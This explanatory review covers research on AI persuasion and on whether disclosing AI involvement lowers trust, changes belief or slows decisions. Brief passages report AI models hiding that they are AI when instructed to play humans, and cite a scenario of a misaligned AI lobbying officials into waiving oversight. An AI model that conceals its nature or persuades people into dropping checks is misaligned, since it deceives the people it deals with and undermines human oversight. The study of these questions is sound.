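# Do people and institutions slow down when they know an AI is trying to persuade them?

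## What does it mean for an AI persuader to speed up or slow down a decision?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people think or do by communicating with them. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do this in conversation, answering objections as they come up. Most research on the subject examines whether people change their minds. Much less examines how long they take to decide, or whether they take longer when they know an AI is trying to persuade them.

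A *counterpart* is the party whose agreement the persuader wants. It may be one person, such as a donor or a voter, or an institution, such as a planning office or a bank's credit committee. *Decision latency* is the time between a request reaching the counterpart and the counterpart's decision.

Forecasters disagree about which way a very persuasive AI would push that number. In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, a system named Agent-5 is allowed to lobby the US government and help its developer get through the bureaucracy. By 2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and both America and China have economic zones where they waive red tape. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying, but much better than a human lobbyist, and the officials trust it. Even then, new medicines pass through the American drug regulator at a pace the scenario describes as unprecedented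 but "still excruciatingly slow". A 2026 forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, assumes that distrust slows people down, and argues that people who distrust very capable AI advisers will therefore lose out to people who trust them.

Others expect resistance. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, also a forum post, recounts a debate in which a friend of the author held that people, unlike software, adapt to new exploits, so society pushes back. The author was not convinced, citing dictators who talked and schemed their way to power anyway. Beth Barnes gives a reason to expect some resistance in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). Our ancestors probably gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so a short talk with an untrusted party should not easily change what people do in important matters. If that is right, a persuader known for winning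 every argument should make its counterparts careful. Being careful tends to take time, for example to get a second opinion or to follow a rule that nobody signs on the day of the pitch. *Defensive slowing* is the extra time a counterpart takes because it suspects manipulation.

### Where the time goes

Decision latency has four parts: the time the counterpart spends hearing the case, deliberating, checking and waiting. Hearing the case includes meetings and reading. Checking may mean verifying facts, taking legal advice or asking for a second review. Waiting is the time when no one is working on the file because it is queued for a committee date or a free official.

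Suppose a city takes 60 days to approve a building project when a human agent makes the developer's case (these figures are invented). An AI then replaces the agent. It answers every question immediately, so hearing the case takes almost no time, and it explains things well enough to halve the time officials spend deliberating. The total falls to 50 days. Now suppose the officials begin to suspect the AI is manipulating them, and they order a second review that takes 20 days.

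| Days spent (invented figures) | Human agent | AI, no suspicion | AI, under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing the case | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliberating | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Checking | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Waiting in a queue | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 50 | 70 |

If the AI saves *h* days on hearing and *d* days on deliberating, and suspicion adds *s* days, the decision takes *s* − *h* − *d* days longer than it did with the human agent. Here that is 20 − 5 − 5, or 10 days longer. Even if the AI had made deliberation instantaneous, it would have saved only 15 days, because the other 45 went on checks and queues, which a good argument about the building does not shorten.

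The AI can save a lot of time only by getting officials to shorten or skip their checks. If it talks them out of the 30-day check, and they never become suspicious, the decision takes 20 days. This is roughly what waiving red tape means in *AI 2027*. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about whether a persuasive AI would lead its counterparts to drop their checks or to add more.

"Slower" is also ambiguous in the example. The suspected AI takes 20 days longer than the same AI without suspicion, which is the defensive slowing, but only 10 days longer than the human agent. An experiment that compares a labelled AI with an unlabelled one can measure the 20-day difference, but it can't show whether handing the job to an AI was a mistake. Real offices also do some steps in parallel. If the second review ran while the file waited in its 15-day queue, it would add only 5 days, and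 the suspected AI would get its answer in 55 days, still sooner than the human agent.

### Trust, belief, compliance and time

Studies of AI persuasion measure several outcomes, and readers easily mistake a result about one for a result about another. *Trust* is how far the person or institution being persuaded relies on the persuader's honesty and competence. *Belief* is what they think is true or right. *Compliance* is doing what the persuader asks, such as paying, buying or signing. *Time* is how long they take to decide.

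People can accept an argument from someone they don't trust, so a fall in trust need not reduce belief. A house buyer may think the estate agent is dishonest and still agree that the roof is new, having seen it. People can also believe something without acting on it. Many think they should give more to charity but don't. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasized this gap between belief and action in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They objected that tests of AI persuasion often measure only whether people believe a claim at the end of a chat, when they have nothing at stake. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at getting people to act against their own interest.

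How long a decision takes can vary independently of how far people are persuaded. A credit committee may believe everything in an application and still approve it three weeks late because a rule calls for an outside valuation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any disclosure, the chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Other participants received an *intent disclosure*, a notice that the AI had instructions to change their minds, and to what end. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much, yet they wrote slightly more messages (an average of 3.4, against 3.0 without a disclosure) and spent more time in the conversation. Time in a chat is not decision latency, since nobody was waiting for an approval, but it does show that the smaller opinion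 shift was not a sign that people had stopped listening.

Those participants had to stay for at least two rounds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that outside a study, people could ignore the chatbot or leave. Wariness can therefore also speed up a decision, by leading to a quick refusal. Psychologists use *suspicion* to mean suspended judgement about someone's motives. A suspicious person has a reason to find out more, but someone whose distrust has settled does not, and can simply end the conversation.

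Quick refusals can make average decision times misleading. Suppose ten requests would each have taken 60 days to approve (these figures are also invented). Wary counterparts refuse five of them after one day and approve the other five after 70. Every approval took longer and half the approvals never came, yet the average fell to 35.5 days, which a careless reader would take to mean that wariness sped things up. Decision times therefore mean little without a record of what the counterparts decided.

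### How persuasive AI is now

AI is now better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. The main evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. For comparison, a control group chatted with an AI about something unpolitical.

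The human opponents included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had picked the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1. (A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. This one excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference.) The AI's lead was 5.6 points over the tournament's top performers, 5.9 over the canvassers and 8.2 over ordinary online workers. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's.

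The fourth experiment measured compliance. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but the sums were very small and people often give to charity without being persuaded, so the result does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Whether laboratory persuasion carries over to higher-stakes decisions is still disputed.

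The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver, and how fast. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of such claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants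 felt that their partner had made things up.

Presenting many claims quickly makes the AI persuasive, and it can either speed up or slow down a decision. A counterpart that only listens gets the whole case in minutes, but one that wants to verify each claim has about three times as many to check, and the findings on accuracy suggest that it would be right to check them. This is an inference from the results, since nobody in these experiments had the job of checking.

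The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. A person or institution that decides months after the pitch may therefore be less persuaded by then, so a persuader has a reason to want a quick answer.

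AI's lead over experts is new. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found no average difference between AI and human persuaders. Studies may use different scales, such as five points or a hundred, so pooling them requires a common measure. The usual one is *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. If scores typically vary by 25 points around their average, a gap of 5 points is a *d* of 0.2, which researchers usually call small; 0.8 counts as large. Hölbling and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which corrects *d* for small samples, and got 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. About 76% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the near-zero average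 included some wins for AI and some losses. The average is best read as a record of earlier systems and simpler tests, because the models ran from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, with no conversation in which an AI could pile up claims.

### Whether the counterpart knows

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking with a human or an AI. Their results therefore show how persuasive the AI was, but not how people respond to *visible persuasion*, where the target knows that an AI is trying to persuade them.

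Whether people know they are dealing with an AI depends partly on the law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems to tell users when they are interacting directly with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The notice must be clear and appear no later than the first interaction, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. Another firm, Sidley, notes an exemption when it is already obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. California's BOT Act also requires bots to identify themselves.

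Article 50 requires *identity disclosure* from a chatbot, which means telling the other party that it is dealing with an AI. The chatbot does not have to reveal what it is trying to achieve. An institution such as a planning office should get a notice when it chats with a developer's AI, but the duty does not cover a submission that the AI drafts and a human agent reads over and sends, because the office has not interacted with an AI.

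Compliance with disclosure laws is another weak point. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, found that the rules in Europe and California give little guidance on what reliable disclosure looks like in a live conversation, and that a business that builds an AI model into its own product can leave out the on-screen label. They also tested whether models disclose that they are AI when a user asks. Most did under ordinary instructions, but far fewer did when instructed to play a human character, and instructions to hide that they were AI could almost eliminate disclosure.

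Counterparts will therefore often have to guess whether they are dealing with an AI. Gausen and colleagues worry that people who can never be sure whether they face a hidden AI may become suspicious by default. If that happens, they would slow down defensively with human persuaders too. The human agent in the example, who used to get an answer in 60 days, might also have to wait for the second review.

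## Does disclosing AI involvement lower trust?

Disclosing AI involvement lowers trust on average, though the size of the drop depends on whom people are judging. Most of the research concerns either people who used AI for their work or AI as a service, such as an automated financial adviser, so the results apply only in part to an AI that argues for its own side.

### People who admit to using AI

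Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In every experiment, participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. Participants judged someone's work, and some of them learned that the person had used AI. They judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and artists, and in some experiments organisations such as investment funds. The participants included legal analysts, hiring managers, students and members of the public. According to *I Use AI at Work*, Schilke and Reimann's summary for the Mexican business school EGADE, the tasks ranged from routine emails to job application letters, tax refund estimates and graphic design.

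*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three examples of the drop in trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These percentages measure how far the level of trust fell, not how many people stopped trusting.

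In the grading experiment, students trusted the professor less when told about AI than when told that a teaching assistant had done the grading, according to reading notes on the paper by a researcher, Glessmer (2025). So delegation alone doesn't explain the lower trust.

Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but frequent AI use did not reduce it.

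Other researchers have found less consistent effects. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one, and only the detailed version lowered readers' trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) reports that disclosure in advertising sometimes raised trust and sometimes lowered it. The disclosure experiments it reviews all used American, Dutch or British samples.

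Hiding AI use is riskier than disclosing it. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when a third party exposed the AI use, for instance with an AI detector. Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found the same in an experiment with 1,500 Americans in December 2024. Participants read four health posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Some saw a label on every post saying that AI had generated or edited it. Others learned only afterwards that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for posts like these and had decided not to say so. Their trust in the CDC was 0.50 points lower on a seven-point scale than that of the group shown the labels.

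Long and colleagues conclude that early labels hurt the credibility of the posts but not of the CDC, a milder effect than Schilke and Reimann found. One possible reason is that Americans already had an opinion of the CDC, whereas Schilke and Reimann mostly study first encounters with strangers. A developer with a long record at a planning office might therefore lose little trust by disclosing that it uses AI, but much more if the office found out on its own.

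### Why admitting it costs trust

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a perception that using AI is illegitimate, meaning improper for the setting. People expect human effort and judgement in jobs like grading or hiring, and someone who admits to using AI draws attention to their departure from that expectation. Three of the 13 experiments tested this explanation, and the results supported it.

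Glessmer reports that people trusted a person who disclosed AI use even less than an autonomous AI doing the same task. A feeling that the person is not doing their job can explain this. A simpler explanation would be *algorithm aversion*, a general reluctance to rely on algorithms because they might make mistakes, but that can't easily account for the result. If it were the only cause, people should trust the autonomous AI least, since a person using AI can catch its errors.

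A follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examined what people find improper about AI use. They asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she has started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate, writing that the practice was unusual, that she was taking the easy route, and that it seemed insincere. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions had already defined appropriateness in terms of common practice, doing one's job properly and sincerity, so the answers partly repeat that definition.

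The accompanying experiment is more informative. Ninety-four people imagined working at a warehouse whose managing director had sent a coworker a dismissal letter. Some saw that ChatGPT had drafted it, and others saw no mention of AI. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a drop of about 15% and a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.46). People particularly want a human to write a dismissal letter, so the effect might be smaller for routine paperwork.

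Participants who learned about the use of ChatGPT also rated the director's methods as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think unusual conduct first makes people wary, quickly, and that people then spend time and effort judging whether the person is diligent and sincere. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot establish this order, because they measured the three judgements but did not vary them separately.

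If Schilke and Reimann are right about the sequence, disclosure should lengthen deliberation as well as reduce trust, and it might lengthen checking too. One trust question was whether participants would be comfortable giving the director a critical task without being able to monitor him, and the two researchers cite earlier research in which people who trusted less relied more on costly monitoring. But the experiment recorded ratings, so we can't estimate the extra time from it.

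The legitimacy account also implies that the penalty will shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, because ordinary conduct doesn't alarm people. The account doesn't fit an AI persuader well. A human agent who lets an AI write the planning application may look lazy, but an AI that openly acts as the developer's agent isn't neglecting anyone's job. Officials might still think less of a developer who didn't bother to send a person. Their more obvious worry would be that the AI is trying to get something out of them, which these experiments didn't study.

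### Trust in AI itself

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants in total. The effects cover judgements of competence, feelings and choices as well as trust. The average *d* was −0.21, meaning that people responded less positively to an AI than to a human. A typical person who dealt with an AI would rank about 42nd from the bottom among 100 people who dealt with a human, ordered from least to most positive.

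The confidence interval for that average runs from −0.29 to −0.14, so there is little doubt that people were somewhat averse to AI overall. But the *prediction interval*, the range where the true effect in one new setting would probably fall, runs from about −1.20 to 0.78, or from very strong aversion to a strong preference for AI. If the settings really differ, this interval stays wide however many studies researchers add, while the confidence interval narrows. If the true effects follow a bell curve, people responded better to the AI in about a third of settings. The average therefore gives little guidance on how any particular planning office or credit committee would react.

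The results varied partly by subject matter. The average was −0.45 in legal and public safety settings and −0.40 in social welfare, against −0.12 in operations and management. A permit application is closer to law than to business operations, so people may be warier of AI in a public office than in a company. The evidence for this is limited, since the legal average rests on 28 effects and the welfare average on 15, and participants mostly judged AI as consumers would, not as officials deciding on somebody's request.

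The AI's performance relative to the human also mattered. The average was −0.53 where the AI performed worse and −0.11 where it performed better, and chance could explain the second figure. People gain from an AI's skill when they use it to detect tumours but may lose from its skill when it is trying to persuade them, so this result doesn't show that they would relax around a superhuman persuader.

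Zehnle and colleagues also found much more aversion to AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28) than to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05). This seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that people trusted an autonomous AI more than a person using one. The findings probably differ because the two sets of participants were judging different things. Consumers judging a service may be reassured that the AI doesn't have full control, while participants judging a worker may see using AI as a shortcut.

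Aversion has weakened over time:

| When the studies appeared | All responses | Judgements, e.g. of competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the most recent group, people judged AI to be about as capable as humans, but they still liked it slightly less and were slightly less willing to choose it. Nothing in the group was published after 2023, so it mostly predates everyday experience with capable chatbots. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and found that people underused AI that would help them and relied too much on AI that was poor, so newer work does not show aversion to AI simply shrinking towards zero.

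Zehnle and colleagues argue that some of the aversion comes from how researchers study it. The average effect was −0.38 in experiments where the same people saw both the human and the AI, twice the −0.19 in experiments where each person saw only one. Seeing both probably makes people think about the difference. A planning office that deals with both AI and human agents makes that comparison too, so the larger figure may be realistic. Zehnle and colleagues also report smaller effects in more realistic studies, but the evidence is thin. Considered separately, field settings, real incentives and measured behaviour each made a difference small enough to be due to chance.

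### Lower trust without better scrutiny

An experiment in China suggests that AI labels can make people's judgement worse, although regulators hope the labels will make people check what they read. *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), a press release about the study, warns that labels may amplify misinformation.

The researchers had GPT-4 write eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network, about food safety and disease prevention. Four were accurate and four repeated debunked rumours. Each of the 433 participants rated all eight for credibility from 1 to 5, and a random selection of the posts carried a red notice that the content had been detected as AI-generated.

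The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points but raised that of false posts by about 0.71. Without the notice, participants could tell the two apart reasonably well, rating true posts about 0.84 points above false ones. With it, they lost that ability and rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference that could be chance.

Participants with more negative attitudes to AI marked down true labelled posts more heavily. On food safety, they believed false labelled posts less than other participants did, but still found them more credible with the label than without it. The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, and as cold, which makes careful explanations less credible. They did not test this explanation. They also suspect that Chinese readers' more favourable view of AI played a part.

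A study of AI-generated images, described by the German science news service idw, found instead that labeling false content made people believe it less. But the labels also made people doubt labeled true content and believe unlabeled false content, and overall participants became worse at telling true from false. The two studies differ on whether labels make false content more or less believable, but both found that people used the label as a substitute for judging the content.

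Labels may also reduce how much people take in. In the CDC experiment, participants who saw an AI label at the start answered fewer questions about the posts correctly. Long and colleagues describe this as 17% less information, but their model gives a 17% fall in the *odds* of a correct answer. Since participants got about 79% of the questions right, that is a drop of only about three percentage points. Still, if the label had made people read more closely, they should have answered more questions correctly.

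People can also rate a source lower without becoming harder to persuade. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that the labels had few other effects. PsyPost describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages were just as persuasive with an AI label as without one.

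## Does knowing it is an AI make people harder to convince or less willing to act?

Knowing that an AI wrote an argument usually makes little difference to how far people change their minds, even though it lowers their trust. But in field experiments it made people less willing to act: those who learned that a caller was a bot bought less and responded less often. These bots were much simpler than today's chatbots and phoned people who had not asked to hear from them, so the results may not carry over to a skilled AI persuader that people have agreed to talk to.

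### Belief under an AI label

The experiment that PsyPost described comes from Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans how much they agreed with one of four policy positions, such as paying salaries to college athletes. GPT-4o had written an argument of about 100 words for each position, citing statistics and an expert, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. They told some participants that the argument came from an expert AI model, told others that it came from a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. After reading the argument, everyone rated the position again.

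Agreement rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label, and chance could explain the differences. There was no control group without an argument, so part of the rise may come from answering the same question twice, but that would affect all three groups equally.

The comparison with unlabelled text matters most for a labelling law. In that comparison, the AI label's estimated effect was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label might therefore have weakened or strengthened the argument by up to about a fifth, but the interval excludes a bigger change. Readers of the labelled and unlabelled text also thought the argument about equally accurate and were about equally willing to share it. Of those shown the AI label, 95% believed it, so they had not overlooked it.

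The results lean slightly against the AI label compared with the human label. When Gallegos and colleagues left out participants who had doubted their label, the argument moved people 1.82 points less when it was labelled as AI than when it was labelled as human, a difference just small enough to be due to chance. Older participants moved about 3 points less with the AI label. The experiment also favoured the AI, because few people have firm views on these four topics and the label called the AI an expert, which may offset some of the dislike that a plain label would cause.

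Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested more firmly held beliefs and used a conversation instead of a single text. Their 955 participants described either a conspiracy theory they believed or some other belief that experts reject. GPT-4o then tried to argue them out of it over two rounds of messages. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert", leaving the second group to assume the expert was a person.

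Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, whoever participants thought they were talking to. Many in the expert group believed the deception. In that group, 45% wrote comments that clearly implied a human partner, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding the participants who suspected an AI did not change the result.

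Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. It favoured, by about 518,000 to 1, the model in which the partner's supposed identity and writing style made no difference. The evidence is weaker than that ratio suggests, because the losing model had several extra terms and a Bayes factor penalises a model for each term that doesn't improve its predictions. Still, the result agrees with the simpler tests.

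The most likely reason the label matters so little is that people are persuaded mostly by the facts in the argument, which the label doesn't change. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue with people about their conspiracy theories. Confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points when the AI argued normally, but by only 3.8 when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

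Labels on pictures work differently from labels on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports two experiments on social media posts with AI-generated images, in which labels reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. These are small effects, measured on the same scale as Cohen's *d*. A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, so learning that an AI made the picture removes that evidence. An argument for paying college athletes can rest on facts such as how much money college sport earns, which are the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

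The same reasoning helps explain how people can trust AI less without becoming much harder to convince. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 participants who had rated their trust in AI beforehand. People who trusted it more changed their minds more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale. But participants with fairly low trust, one standard deviation below average, still lost 10.7 points more confidence in their conspiracy theory than similar people who had chatted about something else.

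### A case where the label did cost the AI

The main contrary result comes from *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). The final sample was 554 people in Britain and the United States who disliked the Covid vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them about their conspiracy theories for three rounds. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others believed their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the deception, the researchers delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

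People who knew they were talking to an AI lost 7 points of confidence in their theory, while those who thought they were talking to a person lost about 13. The AI had the same instructions for both groups, so knowing it was an AI seems to have reduced its effect by almost half.

Participants also rated the supposed AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and felt somewhat more strongly that it was trying to decide for them. Statistically, the difference in perceived neutrality could account for about two thirds of the AI's disadvantage. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and being convinced might well have led them to rate their partner as more neutral.

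The way the researchers selected participants may also have exaggerated the difference. They removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in the human-label group, but had no reason to remove anyone from the AI group. If doubters are also harder to persuade, removing them makes the human label look more effective than it was. The doubters resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they may have kept the most gullible people.

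Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why they found a difference and Boissin and colleagues did not. Health matters to people personally, so they may consider more carefully who is advising them. People may also have grown warier of chatbots after bad experiences and negative news coverage. If so, the 2024 result of Gallegos and colleagues may already be out of date. Neither explanation has been tested directly, because the two studies differed in both topic and timing.

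On most topics, then, an AI label seems to make a persuader only slightly less convincing, if at all. The effect may be much larger when the subject is personal and people are already wary. A planning officer hearing a case for a building on someone else's street is probably closer to the first situation, though an officer whom an AI has misled before might be closer to the second.

### How the label can help

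Knowing that they are talking to an AI can even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Participants believed they were chatting with either an AI or another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's view. Those who thought they were chatting with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

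Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many explained that it had no real opinions or that its makers had fixed them in advance. Arguing with it therefore seemed pointless, whereas another person might be won over. Because people didn't argue back, they also didn't counter the AI's case in their own minds.

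This would make an AI's conversations shorter as well as more persuasive. But most people have little to defend when the topic is exercise times. In the Covid study, participants who knew they were talking to an AI reported looking for flaws slightly more than those who thought they were talking to a person, although the difference could be due to chance. People would also stop believing that arguing is pointless if the AI could make concessions. For example, a planning officer would have good reason to argue with a developer's AI that could agree to take a floor off the building.

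People may also be more willing to listen to an AI because they think it has no agenda. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) examines how people respond to messages that contradict their views. In its experiments everyone read the same message, but some thought people had written it and others thought an AI had. According to Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, those who thought it came from an AI were more receptive in the first two experiments, more willing to share the message and look for further information in the third, and less hostile to the other side in the fourth.

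Participants saw the AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. These results are about openness, and a person can listen to the other side without changing their mind. Looking for more information also takes time, so someone who thinks well of AI might take longer to decide than someone who dismissed the message unread.

This openness is far from general. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted news attributed to AI as little as news from outlets on the other political side, and were just as reluctant to read it. Perhaps an AI has an advantage over a human opponent but not over a source people already like. That would fit both results, since Lu and colleagues used only messages their readers disagreed with.

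The first hint that people might be easier to persuade when they think they are facing an AI came from debates with GPT-4, a model now several generations old. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) asked debaters afterwards whether their opponent had been a human or an AI. Debaters recognised GPT-4 about three times in four, but did no better than chance when their opponent was human. When they thought their opponent was an AI, the odds that they moved closer to its position were 37% higher, with an interval from 3% to 83%. However, the study did not assign these beliefs at random. Debaters who had moved towards their opponent's position might have decided afterwards that the opponent was an AI, perhaps because losing to one was less embarrassing.

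If part of the AI's advantage comes from seeming impartial, making it seem biased should reduce that advantage. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held popular misconceptions about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. All of them knew they were talking to ChatGPT, which tried to correct the misconception in three rounds. Before the conversation, some read a warning that the model was biased against their political party.

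The strongest warning, which included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other party, reduced the change in belief by 28%. Among people who had held their misconception firmly, 34% reversed their view without a warning and 22% did so with this warning. People who saw this warning also wrote more and argued more with the AI.

What people believe about the AI therefore seems to matter more than the mere fact that it is an AI. An AI acting for a developer has an obvious interest in the outcome, so people who know whom it acts for have less reason to think it impartial. The evidence on telling people about an AI's persuasive aim is mixed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that it halved the persuasive effect, while Costello and colleagues found no detectable loss, though their test could have detected only a large one.

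### Buying and answering calls

Experiments on belief ask people to rate their views on a slider, but a company that uses an AI usually wants a sale or a payment. The best-known field experiment on disclosure, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019), found that disclosing the AI sharply reduced sales. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. The calls offered a loan renewal on attractive terms and followed a tight script.

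The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when it did not disclose that it was a bot. Disclosing this before the conversation began reduced purchases by more than 79.7%.

Customers who were told they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it performed no differently. They also spent much less time on the phone, so here wariness did lead to quick refusals. Customers reacted less negatively if they had used AI before or were told about the bot late in the call. Sellers in the EU can no longer reduce the reaction by disclosing late.

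A later field experiment, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), found a much smaller effect. A voice chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers for a platform that matches drivers with loads. When it said at the start that it was a chatbot, drivers were about 11% less likely to respond. Adding interjections and filler words to make it sound more human made drivers 5.6% more likely to respond and about 10% more likely to show an intention to accept the order, and it lengthened conversations by 24.9%. These improvements remained when the chatbot disclosed what it was.

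The driver experiment measured responses, which don't commit a driver to carrying anything, while the customer experiment measured completed purchases. The drivers also had a reason to take the call whoever made it, because it came from a platform that offers them work. We therefore can't conclude from the difference between 11% and 80% that people became more relaxed about bots between the two studies, although they may have.

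### Repaying debts

The most detailed evidence on action comes from *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied a large Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers to collect late payments. The AI understood speech and could answer simple questions, but it worked from fixed scripts, sorted borrowers' replies into seven types and spoke in a voice that people easily recognised as synthetic. The study compares this AI with human callers, not a disclosed AI with an undisclosed one, so it can't isolate the effect of borrowers knowing that the caller was an AI.

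Choi and colleagues compared AI and human callers in two ways. The first used a company rule that left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI almost permanently, while human callers took over larger debts within six days after the due date. Borrowers who owe 299 yuan should be much like those who owe 301, so a jump in repayment at 300 yuan probably comes from the difference in callers. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

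The second was a randomised experiment on larger debts. Human callers handled half of them from the start. The AI handled the other half from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and humans then took over. In both comparisons the researchers measured the money collected as a share of the original overdue payment, and counted late money for slightly less than prompt money. The AI's shortfall, in percentage points, was:

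| Days after the due date | AI almost permanently | AI for four days, then humans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

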